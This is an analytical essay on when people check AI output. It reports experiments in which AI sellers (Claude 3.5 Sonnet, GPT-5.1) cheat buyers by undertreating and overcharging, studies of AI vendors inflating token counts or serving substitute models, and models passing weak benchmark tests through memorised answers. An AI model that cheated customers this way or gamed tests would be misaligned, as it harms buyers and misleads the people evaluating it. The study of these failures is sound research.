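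They argue that firms will use AI unchecked in this zone anyway, because doing so is in their own interest. A firm weighs the cost of checking against its own expected loss and ignores losses that fall on others, as does the user whose client pays for the errors. Catalini, quoted by Murray in *Seeing real value from AI*, calls the result "technical debt accumulating behind the scenes". Competition adds to the pressure, since a firm that waits for human checks may lose business to one that does not.

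This part of the argument is convincing, but the model undervalues unchecked work. In its equations, only checked AI work adds to useful output. Under the decision rule, however, an unchecked AI that is right 97% of the time is worth 85 per job, more than a checked one. Skipping a check is harmful only if the expected loss, including losses to other people, exceeds the cost of checking.

### Will human checking stay expensive?

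The prediction of a widening gap depends on human checking staying expensive. This is partly a matter of definition, because Catalini and colleagues count any check that becomes measurable, such as an automated software test, as work that machines can do. That leaves humans only the checks that nobody has managed to automate. They also accept that some results, such as protein structures and mathematical proofs, are much easier to check than to produce.

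Their formula also multiplies the expert's wage by the whole delay before the outcome is known. They justify this by saying that the expert remains answerable for the result during that time. But a lawyer can read a lease in an hour, even if a bad clause causes no trouble for five years. Being answerable for those years is a risk of loss, which is separate from the cost of checking. An hour-long check is affordable, and users may skip it only because the loss is distant or falls on someone else. Changing who pays for errors would then help more than making checks cheaper.

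Users can also check several steps at once. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (2026) describes a worker who lets the AI carry out a chain of steps, checks only the final output, and repeats the chain until it succeeds. Suppose the AI gets each of three steps right 90% of the time, and each round of prompting and checking takes ten minutes. Handling the steps separately takes 33 minutes on average. The chain succeeds only 73% of the time, but each attempt needs only one round, so it takes about 14 minutes on average. The saving depends on the final check revealing mistakes made in earlier steps. That is plausible for a program that has to run, but less so for a legal memo built on a misread case.

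Even perfect automatic checks would not eliminate human effort. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) points out that someone still has to specify what the AI should produce, and that a test that rejects a wrong answer does not reveal the right one. Using a second AI to check the first could cut costs much further, if the two do not make the same mistakes.

Catalini and colleagues do not estimate how many tasks are in each zone or how fast checking costs are changing. In their model, the share of tasks that AI can do cheaply approaches 100% because they assume that computing power keeps growing. The widening gap is therefore a hypothesis. The 109-minute reviews in *GDPval* suggest that checking long professional tasks is expensive but affordable, at least when the reviewer is an expert.

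### Predictions

Evidence from software, search, law and medicine could contradict the predictions of the decision rule and the four zones. But developers can use easy checks to train an AI as well as to test its work, so AI may be more accurate in fields where work is easy to check, and people might adopt it there for its accuracy alone. The best comparisons are therefore between tasks on which AI is about equally accurate but which differ in how hard they are to check.

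1. **Cheap checks bring adoption.** Where a check costs little compared with the loss from an error, people should adopt AI early, while it still makes many mistakes, and keep checking as it improves. They should find most errors before these do harm. Slow adoption despite cheap checks, or wide use without them, would count against this.
2. **Costly checks bring supervised use if the user bears the loss.** People should delegate but review the results, and save much less time than the AI's speed suggests. They should stop reviewing only when errors are rare or cheap. If a check costs almost as much as doing the job, supervised use should disappear, leaving people either to do the work themselves or to trust the AI.
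3. **Costly checks bring adoption with hidden failures if the loss is late or falls on others.** AI use should spread about as fast as it does where checks are cheap, but with little checking. Hidden-quality failures, meaning errors that users do not notice when they accept and use the work, should come to light mainly through outsiders such as opposing lawyers, auditors or later patients. Low adoption, or careful checking by people who have nothing to lose, would contradict this.
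4. **Better AI can temporarily increase the number of errors in use.** Where checks are costly, people should stop checking fairly suddenly once an AI seems good enough. If errors in use fall steadily with each new model, even where people have stopped checking, this prediction is wrong.

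## Do AI agents and AI vendors cheat customers as human experts do?

An AI agent that sets a business's prices and chooses its treatments might cheat customers the way a mechanic might. The company that sells the AI might also pad its customers' bills. Economists have studied the agents in laboratory markets copied from an experiment with people.

### Human sellers in the laboratory

Dulleck and colleagues had 936 students trade in the market described earlier, where a solved problem is worth 10, the treatments cost 2 and 6, and anyone who stays out receives 1.6. They ran 16 versions of the market, one for each combination of four features that could be present or absent: liability, verifiability, competition between sellers, and reputation, meaning that buyers could recognise a seller they had met before. Groups of four sellers and four buyers played 16 rounds for real money.

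Efficiency in this experiment is the share of the possible gains from trade that the players obtained. It is zero if everybody stays out and 100% if every problem gets the right treatment.

| | No rules | Verifiability | Liability | Both rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No competition or reputation | 18% | 16% | 84% | 81% |
| Reputation only | 27% | 30% | 72% | 71% |
| Competition only | 13% | 34% | 92% | 88% |
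| Competition and reputation | 14% | 46% | 96% | 93% |

In theory, verifiability should work as well as liability. It did nothing on its own and helped only modestly when sellers competed.

Verifiability works only if sellers post equal markups, and without competition or reputation they did so about 4% of the time. They most often posted prices of 6 for the cheap treatment and 8 for the expensive one. If the seller treats honestly, these prices split the gains evenly, giving seller and buyer 4 each from a small problem and 2 each from a big one. But the cheap treatment earns the seller 4 whatever the problem is, so undertreating a big problem gains the seller 2. Under verifiability, sellers undertreated 60% of the big problems.

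Sellers who posted equal markups still gave the expensive treatment to 40% of the buyers with small problems, so unequal markups explain only part of the overtreatment. At prices of 4 and 8, for example, the seller earns 2 either way, while a buyer with a small problem gets 6 from the cheap treatment and only 2 from the expensive one. Dulleck and colleagues suggest that some sellers dislike earning less than the buyer, and overtreating doesn't reduce their profit. The model's assumption that an indifferent seller is honest was therefore too optimistic.

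In other ways people were more honest than the theory predicts. With no rules, 27% of sellers gave the right treatment in all 16 rounds, even though cheating earned more. Reputation reduced overcharging from 88% to 62% but did not reduce undertreatment. Buyers knew only their own history with a seller, and a seller who always undertreats still satisfies every buyer with a small problem.

### Claude as the seller

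*From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (Erlei, 2025) tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a 2024 Anthropic model, in a one-round version of the market with competing sellers. When the AI played both buyers and sellers, every buyer bought if sellers were liable, and none did otherwise. With liability, the market reached its maximum income.

Without liability, the AI sellers set their prices too high and the AI buyers behaved as if they expected to be cheated. The buyers were mostly right, since sellers told to maximise their own income planned to cheat, as did sellers given no objective. When there were no rules, sellers were honest if they were told to maximise the joint income of seller and buyer or to care about fairness. But the buyers could not see these instructions and still stayed away.

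Human buyers were less cautious. With no rules, 66% of them went to a seller when the sellers were human, and between 44% and 50% when the sellers were AI agents. Their greater reluctance to use AI sellers was justified. Only about 30% of the human sellers planned to cheat even one buyer, whereas the AI, instructed to maximise its owner's income, undertreated every big problem and always charged the high price. Erlei had told it that its choices affected real people's earnings. With AI sellers, the four buyers in a group together earned about 4.5 less, and the four sellers 1.2 more, than in a human market with the same mix of problems. Under liability, buyers were equally willing to use either kind of seller, and the two markets were about equally efficient.

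In one version, Erlei gave the AI data from earlier human markets. Under verifiability, the AI then posted prices of 4 and 8, which are equal markups, and 67% of buyers accepted, about as many as with human sellers. The AI gave all of them the cheap treatment, although honest treatment would have earned its owner just as much. These buyers had read the prices as the theory recommends, but a purchase was worth only 1 to them on average (half of 10, minus 4), less than the 1.6 for staying out.

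### Instructions that buyers cannot see

Erlei also let human sellers hand their decisions to the AI. A large majority did, and more of them did so when they could choose its objective. The two most popular choices were the seller's own income and joint income, while a fifth of the sellers chose fairness. Buyers always saw whether a seller had used the AI, but only some of them saw its objective. With no rules, the results were:

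| AI's objective | Efficiency | Average buyer earns | Average seller earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seller's choice, disclosed | 74% | 2.9 | 1.5 |
| Seller's choice, hidden | 52% | 1.7 | 1.4 |
| Always the seller's income, disclosed | 52% | 2.1 | 1.1 |
| Always the seller's income, hidden | 51% | 1.2 | 1.9 |

(Erlei divides actual income by the maximum possible income, so a market without any trade scores well above zero. The percentages are not comparable with those from 2011.)

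Letting sellers choose their AI's objective produced a gain only when buyers could see the choice. When objectives were hidden, 53% of buyers went to selfish AI sellers, which charged the least. Disclosure cut that share to 11% and raised the share who chose an AI that maximised joint income from 20% to 58%. However, sellers have little reason to disclose objectives voluntarily, because they earned most when every AI was selfish and no buyer could see it.

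Disclosure worked partly because it was always true. Outside the laboratory, a seller could advertise a considerate objective and give its AI a selfish one, and Erlei expects consumers to distrust such statements unless regulators enforce them. The sellers in the experiment also did not know that buyers might see the objective. If they had known, more might have chosen a considerate one, for honest or commercial reasons.

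### GPT-5.1 over 16 rounds

Erlei and Meub used a newer model, OpenAI's GPT-5.1, for both buyers and sellers. They ran 50 one-round markets for each combination of rule and instruction, and 15 markets of 16 rounds each. With no rules, the one-round markets collapsed again unless sellers were instructed to maximise joint income. Those sellers attracted nearly every buyer but charged so little that they lost money.

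Over 16 rounds, competition pushed prices down and most buyers started to trade. The table compares these markets with the human ones from 2011. Both had competition but no rules or reputation.

| Sellers | Buyers who trade | Big problems undertreated | Overcharging | Average price paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 73% | 73% | 79% | 5.35 |
| GPT-5.1, no stated objective | 77% | almost 100% | 62% | 4.66 |
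| GPT-5.1, own income | 67% | 100% | 99% | 3.95 |
| GPT-5.1, fairness | 100% | 2% | 4% | 4.37 |
| GPT-5.1, joint income | 100% | 6% | 7% | 3.43 |

Human sellers differ from one another, so a customer has some chance of finding an honest one. GPT-5.1 undertreated nearly everyone or nearly no one, depending on one sentence in its instructions. If many businesses ran the same model with the same instruction to act selfishly, shopping around would not help their customers.

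Sellers that maximised joint income lost 0.8 per round, mainly because their prices did not cover the average cost of 4 for proper treatment. Sellers with the fairness instruction roughly broke even, but under verifiability they earned 0.85 per round, compared with 0.54 for selfish sellers. Honesty can therefore be profitable if the seller charges enough.

Sellers could exploit the AI buyers because the buyers looked at price levels and ignored markups. When undertreatment is certain, buying at a price of about 4 is worth about 1, while not buying is worth 1.6, yet two thirds of the buyers facing selfish sellers kept buying. In the one-round markets with verifiability, buyers rejected average prices of 5 and 9, which carry equal markups, and accepted 4 and 7, which reward undertreatment. The sellers asking 5 and 9 also planned to cheat. Even when buyers could recognise individual sellers,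 they did not punish the selfish ones enough to change how those sellers behaved. Verifiability did not make sellers more honest either. Selfish sellers and those with no stated objective both still undertreated at least 97% of big problems, compared with 53% for humans under the same rule.

Erlei and Meub also report that reputation lowered total income when sellers were selfish and raised it when sellers had no stated objective. Differences in the share of small problems probably explain much of this. An undertreated buyer gains only if the problem was small, so one can infer that share from buyers' earnings. With selfish sellers, it was about 69% without reputation and 48% with it, although the design called for half. With no stated objective, the share was higher with reputation than without it. The rates of cheating are therefore better evidence than the incomes.

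### How much do these games predict?

Neither study shows how often a deployed AI would cheat. The AI had instructions to act as a participant and stay in character. In markets without liability, the instructions also stated that sellers had no legal duty to solve anyone's problem. So even the AI with "no stated objective" was playing a game in which cheating was an obvious move. A company's service agent has different instructions, and its developer may have trained it to refuse to deceive customers.

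Each study also relied on one model, and developers have since replaced both models. Erlei tried several others, including GPT-4o and some of Meta's Llama models, but they could not follow the game reliably. Some of Claude's results did not carry over to GPT-5.1, which sometimes bought under verifiability when acting as a buyer, whereas Claude never did. Newer models might interpret markups better, which could make AI buyers harder to cheat and AI sellers better at cheating.

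The diagnosis in the games is also always correct, so every wrong treatment is deliberate. The games are therefore most relevant to an agent that quotes for repairs or recommends insurance on a seller's behalf, because it may correctly identify what the customer needs and still have an incentive to sell something else.

Liability's success looks like the most robust result, since it held for students, online participants and both AI models. But the experimenters enforced liability by making undertreatment impossible, which no court can do.

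### How AI vendors could pad their bills

Vendors that sell access to a model through an API, a connection for other companies' software, usually charge by the token. This gives them an opportunity to mistreat customers in each of these ways.

The simplest way for a vendor to cheat is to overcharge by reporting more tokens than the model produced. *Is Your LLM Overcharging You?* points out that the same text can be divided into tokens in several ways. If a model writes "Damascus" as two tokens, "Dam" and "ascus", the vendor can report four, "Da", "ma", "s" and "cus", and charge twice as much. The customer sees the same word either way. Each extra token reported adds revenue but no production cost, so misreporting is profitable unless somebody notices. Competition can make this worse, because a dishonest vendor can advertise half the price per token, report twice as many tokens and take customers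 from honest rivals.

Even if vendors had to publish the probability of each token, so that customers could spot implausible divisions of the text, vendors could still overcharge. Finding the most profitable plausible division is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves it quickly in every case. But in a simulation with a small Llama model, a vendor using a simple method that split a few tokens could overcharge customers by up to 11.2%. That figure required settings that allow unusually varied text, and under stricter settings it fell to 1.8% or 0.28%. Charging by the character would remove the incentive to misreport tokens, because the price would no longer depend on how the vendor divides the text, but the vendor's profit margin would then vary from one answer to the next.

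Customers can count characters only in text they can see. Many models write a long chain of reasoning before they answer, and vendors typically show only a summary of it. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) quotes documentation in which OpenAI and Google state that they charge for reasoning tokens, and gives an example of a request that used 2,624 of them. According to *CoIn* (2025), hidden reasoning often accounts for most of the bill.

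Hidden reasoning lets vendors overtreat customers as well as overcharge them. *Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) distinguishes reporting too many tokens from adding reasoning that doesn't improve the answer. Adding useless reasoning is like installing a new cooler in a car that needed only a gasket. It is also harder to prove than a false count, because longer reasoning sometimes helps and even an honest vendor may not know in advance how much a question requires.

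*CoIn* proposes an independent auditor, which detected up to 94.7% of inflated token counts in tests. But *Token Inflation* (2026) shows that vendors can get around such audits as long as they control the evidence the auditor sees. If the customer and vendor can agree on what counts as a result, the customer could pay only for results, and the number of tokens would not matter to the customer.

### Selling one model and delivering another

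A vendor can also answer with a cheaper model than the one the customer pays for. This is overcharging, and it is also undertreatment if the task needed the better model.

In *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025), Cai, Shi and colleagues tested ways to catch such substitutions. Earlier classifiers could tell different models apart by their writing about 98% of the time. Cai and colleagues trained similar classifiers to distinguish full models from quantised versions, which store the same model's numbers less precisely and cost less to run. These classifiers were right about half the time, no better than chance. *Which Model Is Actually Serving You?* (2026) finds that some such downgrades are detectable, depending on the model and the test questions. A vendor can also make detection harder by replacing only some answers, or by recognising well-known test questions and using the genuine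 model for those.

*API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes a cheap audit for models whose weights (the numbers that define them) are public. The auditor sends 200 requests, runs the advertised model on a separate computer and calculates how surprising each answer would be if that model had written it. Legitimate differences in settings tend to make all the answers more or less surprising together, whereas a substitute model produces a few answers that stand out. The audit corrects for the shared shift and counts the outliers.

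The audit's requests cost less than $0.16, and the computing took a few minutes. When one answer in ten came from a substitute model, the audit detected it at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 test settings. In another setting, where the substitute was the previous version of the same model, the audit never detected it. An AI vendor answers so many requests that a customer can easily collect a sample, which a taxi passenger cannot do after one ride. The method does not work for closed models such as GPT or Claude, because outsiders do not have the weights.

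Cai and colleagues discuss secure hardware that could certify which model produced an answer. This would give customers verifiability, but they still could not tell whether a cheaper model would have done as well.

### Have vendors acted on these incentives?

The work on token counts proves that dishonest billing can be profitable and simulates how vendors might do it, but does not show any vendor doing it. The *API-TAIL* audit rarely flagged the 26 services that its developers presumed honest, which is some evidence against large-scale substitution among them. But the developers chose these services partly based on what the providers disclosed, and the audit misses some substitutes.

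The evidence is stronger for unofficial resellers, which offer well-known models at a discount or in countries where the official service is unavailable. In *Real Money, Fake Models*, Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) found 17 of these resellers in use in 187 academic papers and examined three in detail. They sent preset questions to 24 combinations of reseller and model and compared the answers with "fingerprints" of known models. Eleven of the 24 (46%) matched a different model from the one advertised. In a controlled test, the method wrongly flagged an honest service 3% of the time, so false alarms are unlikely to explain most of these mismatches.

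The models that two resellers sold as GPT-5 most resembled GLM-4, a small open model, and the one that another reseller sold as GPT-4o-mini resembled Qwen2.5-7B, also a small open model. A customer might not notice the second swap, because Qwen2.5-7B scored 43% on a test of difficult science questions and the real GPT-4o-mini scored 45%. The gap was clearer in competition mathematics, where Qwen2.5-7B scored 3% and GPT-4o-mini scored 14%.

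Four of the eleven mismatches don't look like a way to save money, because the fingerprint matched a larger or newer model than the customer had ordered. They suggest careless routing or fingerprinting errors more than fraud. The worst drop in quality is unexplained. Gemini 2.5 Flash answered 84% of medical exam questions correctly through Google's official service but only about 37% through each of the three resellers, even though its fingerprint matched the right model every time. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues do not claim to have established anyone's intent.

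The researchers used the official services as the standard of comparison, so their results are no evidence of how honestly OpenAI or Google bill customers. The resellers also have less to lose than those companies. Anonymous individuals run 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time the researchers wrote up their results.

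## Software: does cheap testing make AI code trustworthy?

If cheap testing leads to AI adoption anywhere, it should do so in software. A programmer can run an AI's code within seconds of receiving it, and a program that crashes has plainly failed. Companies also rerun large sets of automated tests after every change at almost no cost, but these tests check only what someone thought to test.

### What each check can find

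Suppose a developer asks an AI to add a "forgot my password" feature to a shop's website. A compiler, which translates source code into a form the computer can run, rejects code that breaks the rules of the programming language, but it does not check whether the feature works. A test can request a new password, follow the link in the email and confirm that the new password opens the account. A reviewer, usually another developer, then reads the code and may notice that the AI wrote a new function for sending emails even though the shop already had one.

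The feature could pass all three checks and still be unsafe. If the link in the email never expires, anyone who gets into an old mailbox years later can take over the account. No test fails, because nobody wrote a test for old links. The reviewer may also miss the flaw, since it comes from missing code. The shop's owner never asked for links to expire and would have assumed that they did.

Code is therefore an experience good in some respects and a credence good in others. The developer quickly learns whether the password reset works. Its security, how easy it will be to maintain and how well it fits what the owner wanted but never mentioned are much harder to judge. A duplicate email function does no harm until somebody changes one copy and forgets the other. (A machine-checked proof can rule out some hidden flaws, but only those that its specification covers.)

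In the earlier decision rule, tests make the checking cost *k* very small, but the share of errors they catch, *d*, depends on the kind of error. Suppose an AI makes 1,000 changes, of which 200 do not work and another 50 work but contain a security flaw. If tests catch 190 of the 200 and none of the 50, 60 faulty changes get through, and 50 of them are insecure. A developer who judges the AI by what later fails in ordinary use will notice only the other ten and think the AI is excellent.

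### How much code AI writes

AI companies adopted AI coding early and now use it for most of their code. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how its staff at first copied short snippets from chatbots into their text editors. By 2025–2026, coding agents were writing and editing entire files. As of May 2026, Claude had authored or co-authored 80% of Anthropic's code, according to *RSI Is the New AGI*, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, gave a similar share for OpenAI in April. "Co-authored" can mean anything from one line to nearly all of a change, so AI's share of the work may be quite different.

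People still do a lot of the steering and checking. Der Spiegel (2026) reports that Anthropic's developers have to check the AI's code line by line because it too often invents something that does not work. *RSI Is the New AGI* describes a wider range of practice, from step-by-step human review to agents that merge code nearly on their own. Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) finds that AI is automating some parts of AI research while humans remain involved. Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet* (October 2026) reports that about 88% of code changes at Google DeepMind still needed a human to steer or contribute, even though AI wrote most of the production code. Steering does not always include checking, since a developer can tell an agent what to build and then barely read the result.

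The decision rule predicts that people will use even an unreliable AI if they can easily discard its failures. OpenAI's figures fit this prediction. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* that the company's agents finished 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help but failed 75% of complex coding tasks that involved running trained models (inference). Top researchers' coding agents nevertheless used as much as $23,000 of computing a day. But companies like OpenAI are unusual customers because they employ expert programmers and sell the tools.

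### Why SWE-bench Verified lost its value

For a while, buyers could compare coding models by one well-known number, their score on SWE-bench Verified. The benchmark, which OpenAI published in 2024, contains 500 real problems from 12 open-source projects. The model gets a description of each problem and the code as it was before a human fixed it. Hidden tests check whether the model's fix works and whether it broke anything else.

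OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026) advised developers to stop reporting SWE-bench Verified scores. At least six engineers had reviewed each of 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious faults in 59.4% of them. Most often, the tests required details that the problem description left out. In one case, they required a function called "get_annotation", so correct solutions that used any other name failed. In another, the tests covered three bugs, but the description mentioned only one.

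These faults affect about 82 problems, or 16% of the benchmark, even if every problem outside the audit is sound. Epoch AI, a research group, had earlier estimated that 5% to 10% of the problems were flawed.

Some of the answers were also in the models' training data. Given only the ID of one task, Gemini 3 Flash reproduced details of the problem and the fix word for word. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one, its reasoning drew on details it recalled from the project's release notes. The best score rose from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, but nobody could say how much of the gain came from better programming rather than memorization.

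OpenAI recommended a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, but later withdrew the recommendation. The best models' scores on its public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken. Some have tests so weak that an incomplete fix passes. Human reviewers judged this to be the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark's tasks, while a review led by AI agents found it in 4.1%.

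Weak tests may well be more common than these audits suggest. The audit of SWE-bench Verified looked only at problems that a model often failed, and a test that lets bad code through is unlikely to cause failures. For anyone choosing a model, the benchmarks were themselves close to credence goods, because the scores looked precise but it took teams of engineers to find out how reliable they were.

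### Would a maintainer accept the code?

The maintainers who run an open-source project decide which proposed changes, called pull requests (PRs), to merge into the official code. METR's *Many SWE-bench passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) compared maintainers' judgments with test results. METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do, asked four maintainers of three projects to review 296 AI-written PRs for SWE-bench Verified problems. The maintainers did not know whether a person or an AI had written each PR. Five models wrote the code, the oldest from mid-2024 and the newest, Claude Sonnet 4.5, from late 2025.

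The maintainers also reviewed 47 fixes written by humans, all of which their projects had merged years before, and accepted only 68%. METR therefore divided the AI's acceptance rates by 68%, so that a model with 34% of its changes accepted would score 50%. This adjustment narrowed the gap between the test scores and the maintainers' acceptance rates from 35 percentage points to about 24. After the adjustment, maintainers would still have rejected roughly half of the AI changes that passed the tests.

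Some of the rejected code was merely verbose or ignored the project's conventions. Some of it broke other code or did not solve the problem, despite passing the tests. Newer Claude models tended to fail less severely. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude 4 Opus, for example, the share of acceptable code hardly changed, but many fixes that would once have failed the tests now fell short only on code quality.

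METR does not take this as a limit on what AI can do, because the models had one attempt and no feedback, whereas a human developer usually gets comments and tries again. But the maintainers ignored the usual requirement that a change come with its own tests, which helped the AI. METR found weak signs that the gap was growing over time, but these mostly disappeared when it counted only the best model of each period.

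Maintainers also rejected nearly a third of the human-written fixes that their own projects had accepted, although they usually thought the code was most of the way to being acceptable. If experts disagree that much about short fixes (the human ones averaged about 17 lines), part of a change's quality is hard to judge even for them.

### How FrontierCode grades

Cognition, which makes the coding agent Devin, built a benchmark around the maintainer's decision. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) presented the first version in June. In that version, a solution passes only if it meets every criterion that a maintainer would insist on. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierCode 1.1*, the next version is graded with hidden tests and a list of criteria written by maintainers, which covers style and project conventions as well as correct behavior.

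Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (October 2026) is stricter. More than 20 open-source developers created its tasks from projects they maintain, each spending over 40 hours per task. A solution scores zero if it misses any blocking criterion. Otherwise it gets a weighted score for the criteria it meets. Many of the new criteria concern thoroughness. For example, if the user reports a bug that also exists in a similar part of the code nearby, a good solution fixes it in both places. Other benchmarks tend to spell out everything. One task in Terminal-Bench 4.0 lists which features to leave out and requires a program at least 5,000 times faster than the original, so the model has little to infer.

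| Model | Score on version 2.0 | Score on version 1.1 | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 45.5% | 54.6% | 9.1 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 42.8% | 53.3% | 10.5 |
| Grok 4.7 | 28.6% | 47.6% | 19.0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 26.3% | 47.5% | 21.2 |
| Kimi K3 | 17.7% | 44.2% | 26.5 |

The best and worst of these models are about 10 points apart on the older version and almost 28 points apart on the newer one. A buyer who saw only the older scores might have thought Kimi K3 was a slightly weaker substitute for Opus 5.5, when it is much worse at the things users don't think to ask for.

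Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1% in November 2026, the best result in the comparison Anthropic published in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*. The figure averages partial scores as well as zeros, so it is not the share of its changes that maintainers would merge. The tasks are also deliberately hard.

Reviews also often found subtle faults in the human-written code that the projects had merged, and Cognition's reference solution differs from that code in 80% of the tasks. In one project, an AI agent found a security vulnerability that the maintainers had missed.

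### Does AI make developers faster?

Whether testing makes AI code trustworthy depends partly on who decides the work is finished. In *The Impact of AI on Developer Productivity* (2023), Peng and colleagues had 95 programmers write a small web server in JavaScript. Those with GitHub Copilot, an early AI assistant, finished about 56% sooner. The task was new, self-contained and complete once it passed a set of tests. Cui and colleagues later found a smaller gain in ordinary work. In three field experiments with 4,867 developers at Microsoft, Accenture and another large company, access to an AI assistant increased the number of completed tasks by about 26%.

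METR's 2025 trial, by contrast, found that experienced developers took 19% longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. Becker, Rush and colleagues recruited 16 developers to do 246 tasks on open-source projects they knew well, and randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had cut it by 20%. They accepted fewer than half of the AI's suggestions, so much of the time they spent prompting, waiting and reading produced nothing they could use.

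The result surprised METR because the best models at the time could solve 40% to 52% of the problems in SWE-bench Verified on their own. METR now finds it slightly less surprising, given how much code that passes the tests is rejected by maintainers. Unlike Peng's programmers, these developers had to meet their projects' real standards.

METR began a second trial in August 2025 and reported on it in February 2026. Developers from the first trial took about 18% less time with AI and new recruits about 4% less, although neither estimate differed clearly from zero. METR called the data unreliable because many developers withheld tasks they did not want to do without AI, and some declined to take part. This probably hid some of the benefit, since people are most reluctant to give up a tool where it helps most. Their reluctance also shows how widely AI had been adopted by the kind of developers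 it had slowed down months before.

Agents have improved a lot since then, so neither trial is a good guide to how fast developers work at the end of 2026. Google reported in October that it saw no significant acceleration of its AI research as a whole. But in late November, Koray Kavukcuoglu of Google DeepMind called AI's help in building its successors a major factor in the lab's recent gains, according to The News International. Writing code is only one stage of the work, and writing it faster also gives reviewers more to read.

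### Did hidden defects grow, and who pays for them?

Security flaws are the clearest example of what tests miss. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) gave coding agents realistic requests for new features in open-source projects and tested the results separately for function and security. One agent, using Claude 4 Sonnet, produced working code for 61% of the requests, but code that was both working and secure for only 10.5%. More than four fifths of its working code was therefore insecure. The researchers chose requests where human programmers had also introduced a vulnerability, so the rate is far higher than in everyday work. Models from late 2026 may do better, but vulnerabilities are hard to notice for anyone who runs only the ordinary tests.

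Other problems appear later. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 807 open-source projects that had adopted Cursor, an AI code editor, with similar projects that had not. The adopters added much more code at first, but the increase faded after about two months. Warnings from automatic code-analysis tools rose by about 30% and code complexity by about 40%, and both increases lasted. The added complexity then slowed the projects down. A warning is not necessarily a defect, but a temporary gain in speed may not be worth a lasting increase in complexity.

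Reviewers also have more to do. Faros AI, which sells software for tracking engineering teams, reported in *The AI Productivity Paradox* (2025) that teams with heavy AI use merged 98% more pull requests but took 91% longer to review them. These teams may differ in other ways, so AI may not be the whole cause, but the pattern is what one would expect if AI speeds up writing code but not reading it.

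None of this shows how many hidden defects exist in total, or whether the average line of AI code is worse than a line written by a person. The total could rise even if AI code were slightly better, because there is so much more of it. The total could also fall, because AI agents now find old flaws, as Cognition's did.

Software fits well with the prediction that people adopt AI early where its output is easy to check. Developers used AI while it still failed often. It now fails much less, but at Google DeepMind, at least, people still steer or contribute to most changes. Easy checking is probably not the only reason for early adoption, because tests also help AI developers train more accurate models. The prediction that people find most errors before they do harm looks right for code that doesn't work, but it is unproven at best for security and maintainability problems.

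Who bears the loss depends on the kind of error. If a test fails, the developer who asked for the code loses a few minutes. A reviewer who has to untangle a bad change loses more time, and in open source that reviewer is often a volunteer. Duplicated or needlessly complex code makes more work for whoever has to change it next. If these people all work for one company, the company bears the total loss, so it has a reason to pay for careful review even if a developer in a hurry has no reason to take the time. The customers of the shop with the unsafe password link bear much of the loss if someone takes over their accounts, but they never see the code and had no say in how carefully anyone checked it.

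## Search: do people check the answers they are given?

Someone who asks a chatbot when voter registration closes in Arizona is in a better position to check the answer than the customers of the shop with the unsafe password link were to check its security. The answer is a single date, often given with links, and the user can check it on the state's election website in a few seconds. If people check answers whenever checking is easy, they should check this one.

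Google puts AI-written summaries, called AI Overviews, above the ordinary results of many searches, and its AI Mode answers questions in a conversation. In July, Google's chief executive said that AI Mode had passed a billion monthly users and that Google had merged the two features (Pichai, *Q2 2026 earnings call*, 2026). By October, Google's Gemini chatbot app also had a billion users, according to Xinhua's *Alphabet reports rising Q3 revenue, falling net income* (2026).

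### How often people open the sources

*Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages* (Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues, 2026) used data from 900 American adults who let the Pew Research Center record their browsing in March 2025. They made 68,879 different Google searches, and about 18% of all searches produced an AI Overview.

| What people did next | With an AI Overview | Without one |
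|---|---|---|
| Clicked on a source cited in the Overview | 1% | – |
| Clicked on an ordinary search result | 8% | 15% |
| Ended their browsing session | 26% | 16% |

The Overviews may not have caused these differences. Google shows them more often for long queries and for questions, which people may treat differently anyway. The gap in clicks remained after Chapekis and colleagues controlled for the wording of the query and each person's habits. The gap in ended sessions was much smaller for questions, apparently because people often stop after asking a question whether or not they see an Overview.

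The 1% figure also understates checking. It covers only the first three sources in each Overview, and someone who opens an ordinary result or types in the election office's address may be checking too. But many people who click just want to read more. Even if every click on a source or result counts as a check, about nine in ten visits to a page with an Overview led to no such check.

Pichai said in July 2026 that Google's AI features were sending billions of clicks to websites every week, which is compatible with Pew's figures. Google handles more than 5 trillion searches a year, according to Search Engine Land, or about 96 billion a week, so two billion clicks would be about two for every hundred searches. Pichai did not say how many AI answers those clicks came from. Google has also redesigned its search pages since Pew collected its data, so people may now click more or less often.

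An experiment can separate the effect of an AI answer from the effect of the question. *Breaking News Out of the Filter Bubble* (2026) analyses an experiment that The Washington Post ran on its website in autumn 2024. Of 37,561 readers who used the site's search, 10,922 saw an AI answer citing up to five articles above the results. According to the study, AI answers made readers' collective attention more diverse. But people can read a wider range of articles without checking the answer against any of them.

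### Wrong answers, unsupported answers and omissions

An AI answer can be wrong. It can also be right but cite pages that do not support it, or leave out something the user needed. Clicking on the source helps in only some of these cases.

The startup Oumi tested AI Overviews for The New York Times with 4,326 searches from SimpleQA, a benchmark of short factual questions. According to the report in the Miami Herald, 85% of the answers were accurate in October 2025 and 91% in February 2026, after Google had moved from its Gemini 2 model to Gemini 3. Oumi also checked whether the linked pages fully backed up the answers. They failed to do so for 37% of the correct answers in October and 56% in February, The Decoder reports. Together these figures give:

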